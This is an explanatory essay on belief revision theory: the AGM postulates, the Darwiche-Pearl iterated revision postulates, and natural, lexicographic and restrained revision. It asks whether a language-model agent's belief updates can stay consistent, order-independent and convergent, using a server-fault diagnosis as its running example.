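# Can an AI agent's belief updates be guaranteed to converge and stay consistent?

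## What consistency, order-independence and convergence mean

Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts them. The agent may be a person, a database or a program. Logicians and computer scientists have studied belief revision as a separate subject since the mid-1980s, when Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM model, named after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the field grew out of programmers' procedures for updating databases and philosophers' criteria for a rational change of mind.

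*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of an agent that believes three things: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Its beliefs can no longer all be true, and logic does not determine which one to give up. AGM theory distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing, contraction removes a sentence, and revision adds a sentence while removing enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

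An agent that revises its beliefs after each new report can go wrong in several ways. It may come to believe a contradiction. Its conclusions may depend on the order in which it reads the reports. It may never stop changing its mind, or it may settle on a false belief. Whether a designer can rule out any of these failures in advance depends on the agent's rule for revising and on the reports it receives.

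### Where a language-model agent keeps its beliefs

Many current agents run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where such an agent holds information. The first is the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. The second is the context window, the text the model processes at one time, including the user's prompt and the conversation so far. The third is a memory store outside the model, which can be text, records or a graph. The agent writes to this store and later copies passages from it into the prompt.

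Some of these places are easier to revise than others. A memory store usually outlasts the session, and its owner can inspect, correct or delete an entry, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember*. Weights last too, but a single fact is hard to locate in them, and changing it may require further edits or retraining.

An agent's weights, prompt and memory store can also contradict one another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses an earlier classification of three kinds of conflict: the prompt may contradict the weights, two documents in the prompt may contradict each other, and the weights may contradict themselves, so that the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. A memory store adds another source of conflict, since a record can remain there after the fact it describes has changed. A claim that an agent is consistent is therefore incomplete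 unless it specifies which of these places it covers, because a memory store can be free of internal contradictions and still contradict much of what is in the weights.

Whether language models have beliefs at all is debatable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests this by checking whether some of a model's answers can be used to predict others. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently framed questions or decisions about every case. They then inferred one number per case, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is decent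 evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the better models, at least on yes-or-no questions, but not that those beliefs change by any particular rule. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons, so a running instance, with its own context, may hold a different belief from the bare model.

### Worlds, belief sets and plausibility orders

Suppose an agent is diagnosing a server that has a disk fault, a network fault or both. A world is one complete way things could be, so it makes every sentence in the agent's language true or false. *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* (Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny, 2026) describes a world as an assignment of 0 or 1 to each basic sentence. Two basic sentences, "there is a disk fault" and "there is a network fault", allow four worlds. The agent already knows that something is broken, which leaves three: "network only",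 "disk only" and "both".

The agent's belief set is everything it is committed to believing, including all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If it believes "network only", it is also committed to "there is no disk fault", to "there is a disk fault or a network fault", and to endlessly many other sentences. The term "committed" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used it to answer the objection that no real reasoner draws every consequence of what it believes. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) observes that a belief set is infinite except in very simple cases, so no computer can store it sentence by sentence. A computer can instead store a belief base, which is a finite list of sentences from which the agent's other beliefs follow. A list of facts in a memory store looks much more like a belief base than a belief set.

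A plausibility order ranks the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) requires that any two worlds be comparable, that the order be transitive (if u is at least as plausible as v, and v as w, then u is at least as plausible as w), and that every non-empty set of worlds have at least one most plausible member. The agent believes exactly what is true in all the most plausible worlds. In symbols, the agent believes p when min(W) is a subset of [p], where min(W) is the set of most plausible worlds and [p] is the set of worlds where p is true.

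The server agent begins with this order:

1. network only
2. disk only
3. both

The ranking might reflect experience, since network trouble is common, disks fail less often, and two faults at once are rare. Before any report arrives, the agent believes that there is a network fault and no disk fault. It then receives two reports, first "there is a disk fault" and then "there is a network fault". The first contradicts what it believes. Both reports are true only in the world "both", which is last in the ranking. The agent's final beliefs depend on its revision rule, and well-known rules give different answers. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) uses the same structure, with letters in place of faults, to show that an agent using one such rule can miss a truth that it would find using another.

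### Same beliefs, different revisions

Two agents with the same beliefs can end up with different beliefs after hearing the same news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob. Let p be the sentence that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and q the sentence that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief base contains p and q. Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q".

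Their belief sets are identical. Bob can derive q from his two sentences, and Abe can derive "p if and only if q" from his, because two true sentences have the same truth value. Now both learn that the party will not support the proposal, so p is false. Each deletes p and adds its negation. Abe still has q on his list, so he still expects Ms Smith to vote in favour. Bob still has "p if and only if q", so he concludes that q is false too. Their common belief set did not show that Abe believed q independently of p, whereas Bob had inferred it from the party line.

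A plausibility order can record it. Both men start with the same most plausible world, in which p and q are true. Among the worlds where p is false, Abe ranks the one where Ms Smith votes in favour above the one where she does not, and Bob ranks them the other way round. The news about the party rules out the top world, so the world each man had ranked second becomes his most plausible.

Two agents can end up in this position even if they start out alike. Baltag and colleagues describe a case in which both agents rank three worlds, s, t and u, in that order, with the most plausible first. One agent hears a report that is true in s and u, which moves u above t. The other hears a report that is true in all three worlds, which changes nothing. Both still believe that s is the actual world. If the next report is false in s and true in t and u, the first agent comes to believe that u is the actual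 world, and the second that t is.

For this reason the theory of repeated revision works with epistemic states, which consist of the agent's beliefs and whatever determines how it will revise them, such as a plausibility order. *Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (2019) credits Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl (1997) with the insight that a belief set alone is not enough for an agent that has to revise more than once.

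Degrees of belief raise the same issue. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, compare an observer who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin with another who has seen twenty in forty. If both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, each now gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads and n the number of tosses, which is one half for both. After one more head, the first observer moves to 3/5 (0.6) and the second to 22/43 (about 0.51).

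### Four guarantees

Consistency after every step means that the agent's beliefs never contradict one another, so there is always at least one world in which all of them are true. The AGM model requires this whenever the new report is not itself a contradiction. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence of the language, and an agent that reaches it has lost all record of what it used to believe and what it did not. By contrast, a belief base that lists both p and its negation still has its other entries, and the agent can repair it by deleting some entries.

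Order-independence means that the same reports lead to the same beliefs, whatever order they arrive in. The server agent would be order-independent if it reached the same final diagnosis whether it heard about the network or the disk first. This matters when messages are delayed, or when two agents receive the same messages by different routes and should agree afterwards.

An agent settles if its beliefs stop changing after some finite time, whether or not anyone knows when that time has come. The rest of the plausibility order may keep changing, as long as the most plausible worlds stay the same.

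Convergence to the truth is a stronger condition, which requires the beliefs to settle on the actual world. Baltag and colleagues define it for streams of reports that are sound (every report is true) and complete (every truth the agent could observe eventually appears). A learning method identifies a world in the limit if, on every such stream for that world, there is a finite stage from which it always names only that world. Schwind and colleagues allow false reports, so they instead require the probability that the agent singles out the actual world to approach one as reports accumulate. By itself, this condition is weaker, because it makes a mistake at any given late step improbable but doesn't guarantee that mistakes eventually stop. For an agent with degrees of belief, the corresponding condition is that the probability it gives to the truth approaches one.

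An agent can have all the other properties without converging to the truth. For example, an agent that never changes its beliefs is consistent and settled, and the order in which reports arrive doesn't affect its final beliefs. But if it believes "network only" and the server has both faults, it will always be wrong.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. If it keeps every report it receives, it ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the reports arrive in, but those beliefs become inconsistent as soon as two reports conflict. An agent that believes only the latest report is consistent as long as each report is, but it will keep changing its mind indefinitely if two sources keep contradicting each other. Convergence concerns only the long run, so an agent may hold contradictory beliefs for its first thousand steps, or beliefs that depend on the order of the reports,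 and still arrive at the truth.

Researchers have studied some of the four more than others. Belief revision theory has concentrated on consistency, while a neighbouring field, learning theory, studies how an inquirer can reach true beliefs, often with methods that break the AGM rules. Few researchers have checked whether revision rules lead to the truth. Schwind and colleagues find this surprising and name Baltag and colleagues as the only exception they know of, though Kevin Kelly also published on the reliability of repeated revision in 1999.

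### What a theorem, a simulation and an experiment can establish

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including infinite sequences of reports, which nobody could test. It guarantees nothing about other cases. The convergence theorem of Schwind and colleagues assumes that the reports are independent and that each is more likely to fit the actual world than any other given world, by at least a fixed margin. An agent that reads ten copies of one rumour does not meet the independence assumption.

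A proof about an exact revision rule does not automatically carry over to a program that approximates it. Almeida and Casals stress that exact AGM revision is intractable in the worst case and that large systems therefore have to approximate it.

Simulations can estimate how long convergence takes, which limit theorems often leave open. Schwind and colleagues ran their rule on batches of 1,000 random sequences, with 64 possible worlds. When the actual world was 20 percentage points more likely than any other to fit a report, the agent needed fewer than 50 reports on average. Because a simulation can't run forever to confirm that a belief never changes again, they counted a run as converged once the agent had singled out the actual world 50 times in a row. They generated reports that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the results don't show how the rule performs on reports that violate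 them.

One clear failure in an experiment refutes the claim that a system always has some property, but no number of successes can prove it. Experiments can also check whether a system meets a theorem's assumptions. Li and colleagues found that nine language models treated 64 coin tosses as worth 20 to 53 observations when the prompt listed them one by one, and as worth 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals, although the evidence is the same for an ideal observer. A theorem about ideal observers does not apply to models that behave like this. But the failure depended largely on how the researchers ran the models. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the prompt, the figure was between 58 and 67 in either format, close to the correct 64.

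## What the postulates for repeated revision guarantee

Of the four guarantees, belief revision theory comes closest to delivering consistency after every step. The argument starts from the eight postulates of the 1985 AGM model. Each postulate constrains the result of a revision but not how the agent computes it. In the table below, K is the agent's belief set, p and q are sentences, ¬p is the negation of p, and K ∗ p is the belief set after revision by p. K + p is the expansion of K by p, which contains K, p and everything that follows from them together. The postulates' names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

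| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p), where Cn(X) is the set of consequences of X | The new beliefs include all their own logical consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adopts nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs together with p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up |
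| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a self-contradictory input can make the beliefs contradictory |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by "p and q" yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the beliefs after p, revising by "p and q" yields no less |

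These conditions are weak enough to allow amnesic revision, a rule discussed in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) that satisfies all eight postulates. Under this rule, an agent keeps all its old beliefs when a new sentence is compatible with them. When the new sentence contradicts them, the agent drops every old belief and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. For example, an agent that wrongly believed its printer had paper could find the tray empty, forget all the chemistry it knew, and still obey the AGM model.

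### Revision as a move to the most plausible worlds

A revision rule satisfies the eight postulates if and only if it can be defined by a plausibility order whose most plausible worlds are exactly those in which everything in K is true. Under such a rule, an agent that revises by p believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where p is true. In symbols, [K ∗ p] = min([p]). Adam Grove proved a version of this result in 1988, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved one in 1991 for languages with finitely many basic sentences.

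It is fairly easy to check that such a rule satisfies the postulates. Success holds because p is true in every world the agent selects. Vacuity holds because, if p is true in some of the top worlds, those are the most plausible worlds where p is true. For Superexpansion and Subexpansion, suppose q is true in some of the most plausible worlds where p is true. Then the worlds among them where q is true are the most plausible worlds where both p and q are true.

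The other half of the proof constructs a plausibility order on worlds from a revision rule. In a finite language, for any two worlds v and w, some sentence is true in exactly those two. If the agent considers v possible after revising by that sentence, v counts as at least as plausible as w. Superexpansion and Subexpansion ensure that these pairwise comparisons form a single transitive order.

### Why the beliefs stay consistent

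Suppose an agent ranks a finite, non-empty set of worlds by plausibility. After each input, it reorders these worlds so that the top ones are those it had ranked most plausible among the worlds where the input is true. If every input is true in at least one of these worlds, the agent's beliefs stay consistent after any number of inputs.

The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. Before any input arrives, at least one world is most plausible, because the set of worlds is finite and not empty. Everything the agent believes is true in that world, so its beliefs cannot contradict each other. If the agent still has a plausibility order over the same worlds after n inputs, and the next input, p, is true in at least one of them, then some world is most plausible among those where p is true. The revision makes that world most plausible overall. Everything the agent now believes is true in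 it, so the beliefs are again consistent. The revision also produces another order over the same worlds, so the same argument applies to every later input.

The inputs don't have to be true or compatible with one another. An agent that hears p, then ¬p, then p again has consistent beliefs after each input, although those beliefs may never settle.

The proof does need every input to be consistent. If an input contradicted itself, Success would still require the agent to believe it, and Closure would then require the agent to believe everything. In practice, the input must also be true in at least one world that the agent still ranks. The server agent has already excluded the world in which nothing is broken. The report "nothing is broken" is consistent, but it is true in none of the three remaining worlds, so the proof does not cover it.

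Conditioning runs into this problem more often because it deletes worlds instead of reordering them. After the report "there is a disk fault", it leaves only the worlds "disk only" and "both". If a later report denies the disk fault, no world remains. An agent that conditions avoids the problem only if all its inputs are true together in some world.

The proof also assumes logical closure and unlimited reasoning. It applies to the belief set, but a program stores a belief base and has to keep that base matched to the most plausible worlds. To do this exactly, the program must find those worlds at every step, and a language with only 30 basic sentences has more than a billion worlds. An agent that fails to notice a conflict between two stored sentences will keep both, and the theorem does not rule this out.

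### What the AGM postulates leave open

The consistency proof requires only that the new plausibility order exists and has the right worlds at the top, and the AGM postulates determine no more than this. When the server agent hears "there is a disk fault", the postulates require "disk only" to be at the top but let the other two worlds, "network only" and "both", follow in any order. The next report, "there is a network fault", is false in "disk only", so the agent's beliefs depend entirely on how it ranks the other two. It believes whichever it ranks higher. If they tie, it believes that there is a network fault and has no opinion about the disk. All three outcomes satisfy all eight postulates.

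The postulates determine the result of a second revision only when the second report, q, is compatible with what the agent believes after the first, p. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision* that the agent must then end up with K ∗ (p ∧ q), as if both reports had arrived together. By Vacuity, the agent simply adds q to K ∗ p, and the last two postulates equate the result with a single revision by "p and q".

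The wording of a report can still affect what an agent believes after a later revision. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, describe an agent that believes "p or q" and then learns p, either from the sentence p or from the sentence "not not p". It believes p afterwards in both cases, as Extensionality requires. But if it next learns that p is false, it may conclude q in one case and ¬q in the other, because the AGM postulates, restated for epistemic states, constrain only the beliefs after each revision and not the rest of the plausibility order. Booth and Meyer therefore require equivalent inputs to produce the same order.

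### Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four further postulates to constrain later revisions and protect an agent's conditional beliefs, meaning what it would believe if it learned a given sentence. They state the postulates for epistemic states because the second would contradict the AGM postulates if both applied to belief sets alone. Below, E is an epistemic state, Bel(E) is its belief set, and E ∗ p ∗ q is the state after the agent has received p and then q. Given the AGM postulates, each of the four is equivalent to a constraint on the plausibility order.

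C1 requires that if q entails p, then Bel(E ∗ p ∗ q) = Bel(E ∗ q). A more specific report therefore makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the garden, and then that there is a robin there, ends up with the same beliefs as someone who hears only about the robin. Under C1, p-worlds keep their order relative to one another when the agent learns p.

C2 requires that if q entails ¬p, then Bel(E ∗ p ∗ q) = Bel(E ∗ q). When the second report contradicts the first, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had from the second report alone. Suppose a traveller hears that the train leaves from platform 1, then that it leaves from platform 2 instead. The traveller should believe what the second announcement alone would have supported. Under C2, revising by p keeps the worlds where p is false in the same relative order.

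C3 requires that if p ∈ Bel(E ∗ q), then p ∈ Bel(E ∗ p ∗ q). Suppose a cook would infer from the smell of smoke that the toast is burning. If someone first tells the cook that the toast is burning, the cook must still believe it after smelling the smoke. In the plausibility order, a p-world that is strictly more plausible than a ¬p-world must remain so after revision by p.

C4: If ¬p ∉ Bel(E ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ Bel(E ∗ p ∗ q). A report must not count against the claim it reports. If news of a rail strike would not convince a manager that Ana is away, it must not do so after the manager has been told that Ana is in the office. The constraint is the same as for C3, but with "at least as plausible" in place of "strictly more plausible".

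Together, the constraints let worlds that fit a report rise relative to the others, but they forbid any reordering within either group.

Jin and Thielscher prove that C2 is the only one of the four postulates that amnesic revision violates. For example, a detective might believe that Anna or Ben took a key, hear that it was Anna, and then hear that it was not Anna. An amnesic detective no longer believes that it was one of the two. C2 requires the detective to conclude that it was Ben, because the last report alone would have led to that conclusion.

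C2 is also more controversial than C1, which almost everyone accepts. Konieczny and Pino Pérez object to it with the example of a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. An engineer who knows nothing about the circuit hears that both parts work, and then that the adder does not. Under C2 the engineer must stop believing that the multiplier works, although nobody has cast doubt on it. Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 treats "both parts work" as one indivisible piece of information. If the engineer learns about the two parts in separate reports, C2 no longer requires giving up the belief about the multiplier. This seems a fair defence of the postulate, but it has a drawback for anyone who builds an agent, because the way the program splits a message into sentences then affects which beliefs it keeps.

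### Three rules applied to the server

Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993, moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the report to the top and leaves the others in their old order. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak proposed, moves every world that fits the report above every world that does not, and keeps the old order within each group. Restrained revision, Booth and Meyer's own rule, moves the same worlds to the top as natural revision, and changes the rest of the order only by breaking ties in favour of worlds that fit the report.

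The server agent again starts with the order "network only", "disk only", "both".

| Rule | Order after "there is a disk fault" | Order after "there is a network fault" | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | disk only, network only, both | network only, disk only, both | network only |
| Lexicographic | disk only, both, network only | both, network only, disk only | both |
| Restrained | disk only, network only, both | network only, disk only, both | network only |

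All three rules satisfy the AGM postulates and C1 to C4, so these postulates do not determine the diagnosis. The agents that use natural and restrained revision reject a report they had accepted one step earlier, although the two reports are compatible. If the reports arrived in the opposite order, natural revision would end at "disk only". Among rules that satisfy all these postulates, natural revision changes the plausibility order the least and lexicographic revision changes it the most.

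Booth and Meyer's results also show how the three rules differ in the beliefs they produce. If p arrives first and then q, each rule produces either the beliefs that q alone would have produced, so that p has no effect on the final beliefs, or those that "p and q" would have produced. Under lexicographic revision, p has no effect only if p and q are logically incompatible. Under natural revision, p has no effect whenever the agent, having heard p, believes that q is false. Restrained revision also requires that the agent would have believed p to be false if it had heard only q. The server reports meet both conditions, because the agent believes that the network is fine after hearing about the disk, and would have believed that the disk was fine if it had heard only about the network.

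### Losing everything at the first contradiction

Natural and restrained revision give different results when there are ties. In Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example, an observer sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and believes that it is one. As it comes closer, the observer sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and says that it is not a bird but some kind of mammal. The observer has no reason to stop believing that the animal is red.

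Under natural revision, however, the observer stops believing that the animal is red. At first, red and non-red birds tie for most plausible, and red and non-red animals that are not birds tie below them. Seeing that the animal is red moves "red bird" to the top and changes nothing else. When the expert rules out birds, the remaining possibilities still tie, so the observer has no opinion about the colour. Restrained and lexicographic revision would both have broken that tie in favour of red.

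An agent using natural revision can lose much more than one colour. Suppose it receives a series of reports, each compatible with its beliefs at the time, and then one that contradicts its beliefs. Friedman and Halpern explain that the agent goes back to the last point at which its beliefs were compatible with the contradicting report and revises from there, as if it had never received the reports in between. If the observer had also noted the animal's size, its long tail and what it was eating, the observer would lose those beliefs too.

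Jin and Thielscher trace the problem to a gap in the postulates. They define one belief as depending on another if the agent would lose the first on learning that the second is false. The animal's colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. But natural revision gives the new belief "red" the lowest possible strength and doesn't add the conditional belief "red, even if it is not a bird", so "red" comes to depend on "bird". C1 to C4 preserve some conditional beliefs and block others, but none of them requires the agent to add this one.

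Their remedy is a further postulate, which they call independence: if ¬p ∉ Bel(E ∗ q), then p ∈ Bel(E ∗ p ∗ q). An agent that hears p and then q must still believe p, unless hearing q alone would have led it to reject p. Learning only that the animal is not a bird would not have led the observer to deny that it is red, so the observer must keep believing that it is red. Natural revision violates this postulate.

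Jin and Thielscher prove that, given the AGM postulates, independence is equivalent to a condition on the plausibility order. The condition is that if a p-world is at least as plausible as a ¬p-world, it becomes strictly more plausible once the agent learns p. To see that the condition implies independence, suppose that learning q alone would not make the agent reject p. Then p is true in at least one of the most plausible q-worlds, v. Learning p puts v strictly above every q-world where p is false, so if the agent then learns q, p is true in all the most plausible q-worlds and the agent believes it. Conversely, assume independence, take a p-world v that is at least as plausible as a ¬p-world w, and let q be true in v and w only. Learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, since v would be among its most plausible worlds. By independence, the agent believes p after learning p and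 then q, which is possible only if learning p put v strictly above w.

Booth and Meyer arrived at the same postulate, independence, on their own. They call a revision rule admissible if it satisfies independence, C1, C2 and the AGM postulates with their stricter version of Extensionality. Any admissible rule also satisfies C3 and C4. Lexicographic and restrained revision are both admissible. Booth and Chandler's *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* describes independence as popular and more modest than proposals that reduce an agent's whole epistemic state to a plausibility order.

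Independence is too weak to guarantee that the disk report survives in the server example. If the agent had heard only that there is a network fault, it would have believed "network only" and so rejected the disk fault. The postulate therefore doesn't apply, and an admissible rule may still end at "network only".

A stronger postulate requires a report to survive the next one whenever the two are logically compatible, and lexicographic revision satisfies it. Jin and Thielscher think this postulate is too strong. In their example, Alice's parents taught her that people who lie are not good. After a first date with Bob, she believes he is good, but then a reliable friend tells her he has lied. Lexicographic revision forces her to keep believing that Bob is good and to abandon what her parents taught her. It would be at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob.

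### What an input means

If both server reports are certainly true, "both" is the only possible diagnosis and natural revision gives the wrong answer. If the disk report came from an unreliable monitor, "network only" may well be the better guess. The postulates do not distinguish between these cases, which is Friedman and Halpern's main objection to the whole approach. They argue that nobody can judge whether a postulate is reasonable without describing the agent's inputs, and in particular whether the agent knows them to be true or merely believes them.

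They first criticize the Success postulate. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a heavy book and a very light one from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. The scientist will probably not give up the belief after a single trial, so Success is too strong if inputs are observations of this kind.

They also question the principle that hearing what one already believes changes nothing. Suppose an agent believes both p and q, and q more firmly. If it learns that they are not both true, it keeps q and gives up p. But if someone first repeats p, the agent's beliefs stay the same, though it may come to hold p more firmly than q. The same news then leads it to keep p and give up q.

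Friedman and Halpern work out in detail what follows if inputs count as knowledge. Reports then never contradict one another, because all of them are true in the actual world. When p and q are jointly consistent, learning p and then q has the same effect as learning "p and q", so the server agent must end at "both". C2 never applies, because it concerns reports that contradict earlier ones. They only sketch the alternative, in which observations are noisy. There the agent combines how plausible it found each world beforehand with how plausible it is that it would receive the report in that world. A single surprising report may then not change its mind, so Success no longer holds.

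Some proposals supply part of the missing information. Gärdenfors takes the inputs to be sentences that the agent has already decided to accept. Friedman and Halpern find this reasonable but observe that the decision is itself difficult and depends on what the agent already believes. Credibility-limited revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, builds that decision into the rule. The agent revises only by sentences that it considers credible and otherwise keeps its beliefs as they are. This gives up Success, but an agent that starts with consistent beliefs stays consistent, because an accepted input leads to an ordinary revision and a rejected one leaves its beliefs unchanged.

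Another option is to attach a strength to each report, as Jin and Thielscher do in a rule called reinforcement revision. Every world has a numerical rank, with 0 for the most plausible. When a report of strength m arrives, the rule lowers the ranks of all the worlds that fit the report by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them reaches 0, and adds m to the ranks of all the others.

Let "network only" have rank 0, "disk only" rank 1 and "both" rank 3. After a report of strength m that the disk has a fault, "disk only" has rank 0, "both" has rank 2 and "network only" has rank m. A report of a network fault then leads the agent to believe whichever of "both" and "network only" has the lower rank. With m = 1 that is "network only", and with m = 3 it is "both". With m = 2 the two tie, and the agent believes there is a network fault but has no opinion about the disk.

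Jin and Thielscher prove that reinforcement revision satisfies the AGM postulates, C1 to C4, and independence, even when the strengths vary from report to report. The same rule can therefore satisfy every postulate discussed so far and still reach any of the three diagnoses, depending on strengths that the postulates do not specify. Friedman and Halpern had already asked how firmly an agent should hold a new belief, and found no particular answer well motivated. Strengths also add up when a report is repeated, which is appropriate if the sources are independent but not if they are all repeating a single rumour.

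Booth and Meyer accept that the right revision rule depends on the context, the source of a report and how firmly the agent holds its beliefs. They describe someone who sees a distant creature that is clearly red. A bystander says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and turns out not to be a bird. Restrained revision keeps the belief that it is red, which seems right. Now suppose the creature only seemed red and the bystander is an expert on birds. The sentences are the same, but now it seems right to conclude that the creature isn't red, as lexicographic revision does.

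They also give a case where restrained revision does badly. A teacher believes that one of the boys in a class won a mathematics competition. Each boy in turn says that either he or one of the girls won, and the teacher believes them all. Restrained revision leads the teacher to conclude that the last boy won, while lexicographic revision leads to the much more sensible conclusion that a girl did.

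Booth and Meyer conclude that an agent should switch between rules, and that its epistemic state should contain enough information to choose the rule. They acknowledge that this moves the original problem up a level. A richer state can determine the agent's next plausibility order, but something must then determine the next richer state. They conjecture, but do not prove, that with enough constraints the regress stops at some level.

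## When the order of the reports changes the result

If an agent always believes its newest report (success) and never contradicts itself (consistency), its beliefs must sometimes depend on the order in which reports arrive. Let p be a sentence that could be true or false, such as "there is a disk fault". By success, an agent that hears p and then ¬p ends up believing ¬p, and an agent that hears ¬p and then p ends up believing p. If order made no difference, the final beliefs would be the same in both cases and so would contain both p and ¬p, violating consistency.

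The proof assumes nothing about plausibility orders or how the agent computes its beliefs, so a richer epistemic state doesn't help. It also extends to larger groups of reports that cannot all be true, even when any two of them can. For example, the reports could be "there is a disk fault", "there is a network fault" and "there is only one fault". Any of these can arrive last, and success then requires the agent to believe it. If every order led to the same final beliefs, those beliefs would include all three reports and be inconsistent.

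A designer therefore has to give up success, consistency or order-independence. Conditioning deletes the same worlds whatever the order of the reports, but no world remains after reports of both p and ¬p, so consistency is lost. The AGM rules keep success and consistency, so their result can depend on the order of the reports.

### Reports that could all be true

The proof does not apply to reports that are jointly consistent, but some rules still give different results when such reports arrive in a different order. The table shows the server agent's final plausibility order under two rules, when the agent starts with the order "network only", "disk only", "both".

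| Rule | Disk report, then network report | Network report, then disk report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | network only, disk only, both | disk only, network only, both |
| Lexicographic | both, network only, disk only | both, disk only, network only |

Under natural revision, the agent believes that only the most recently reported fault is present. Each report moves just the highest-ranked world that fits it to the top. This is never the world with both faults, because a single-fault world that fits the report always ranks above it.

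*Belief Revision and Rational Inference* also proves that, under the AGM postulates, revising by p and then by q has the same result as revising once by "p and q" if q is compatible with the agent's beliefs after the first revision. The order of two compatible reports can therefore matter only if one of them contradicts what the agent believes after accepting the other. In the server example, each report contradicts what the agent believes after accepting the other.

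Lexicographic revision ends at "both" in either order. More generally, its final beliefs don't depend on the order of the reports if all the reports are true together in at least one world that the agent ranks. To prove this, let v be a world where every report is true and w a world where at least one is false. When the last report that is false in w arrives, the rule puts v above w. Any later reports are true in both worlds, so v stays above w. The top of the final order therefore contains only worlds where every report is true. These worlds never change places with one another, because the rule keeps the old order among worlds that fit a report. The agent ends up with the worlds it originally ranked highest among those where every report is true, whatever order the reports arrive in.

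This guarantee has a drawback. An agent that satisfies success and reaches the same beliefs whatever order the reports arrive in must believe all of them, because any of them might have come last. That is why Alice could not give up her good opinion of Bob under lexicographic revision, even after hearing that he had lied. A rule that satisfies success can let her change her mind about him only if it gives a different result when she hears about the lie first.

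Lexicographic revision makes the agent's beliefs independent of the order of the reports, but not its whole plausibility order. In the table, "both" is at the top in either case, but the other two worlds swap places. If the agent then hears that there is only one fault, it will believe "network only" if it heard about the disk first, and "disk only" if it heard about the network first. Two copies of an agent could therefore receive the same two messages in different orders, agree on the diagnosis, and then disagree after the same third message.

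### When the newest report should win

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) point out in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging* that an agent automatically gives priority to recent reports if it revises after every report and satisfies success, meaning it always accepts the newest one. They see no reason for this priority when the reports concern a fixed fact. In their example, someone comes home to three answering-machine messages from friends describing the same party. The order of the messages doesn't indicate which friend is right. For an event in ancient history, older accounts may deserve more weight, since their writers lived closer to it.

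Later reports can also be more reliable. Schwind and Konieczny (2020), in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, consider ordinary revision suitable for school lessons and for the succession of scientific theories, where newer material corrects older material. For everyday evidence, they reject the assumption that newer means more credible. A designer should therefore use arrival order only where it is a good proxy for reliability.

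It is a different matter when the world itself has changed. Logicians call a change of belief about a fixed world revision and a change of belief about a changing world update. Katsuno and Mendelzon formalised the distinction in 1991. As Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*, revision uses one plausibility order for the agent's beliefs as a whole, while update uses a separate order for each world that the agent considers possible. The order for a world w, written ≤<sub>w</sub>, has w itself at the top, and one can read it as ranking the other worlds by how close they are to w. The result of updating K by p, written K ◇ p, collects the closest p-worlds to each starting point:

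[K ◇ p] = the union, over all w in [K], of min([p], ≤<sub>w</sub>)

Suppose the server agent believes that either the disk or the network is faulty, but not both, and does not know which. An engineer's report then gives it the new sentence "there is a disk fault". If the engineer means that the disk was the faulty part all along, this calls for revision, and the agent concludes that the network is fine. If the engineer means that the disk has just failed, this calls for update, which handles each possibility separately. If the disk was already faulty, nothing has changed, but if the network was, both are now faulty. The agent therefore believes that there is a disk fault and has no opinion about the network.

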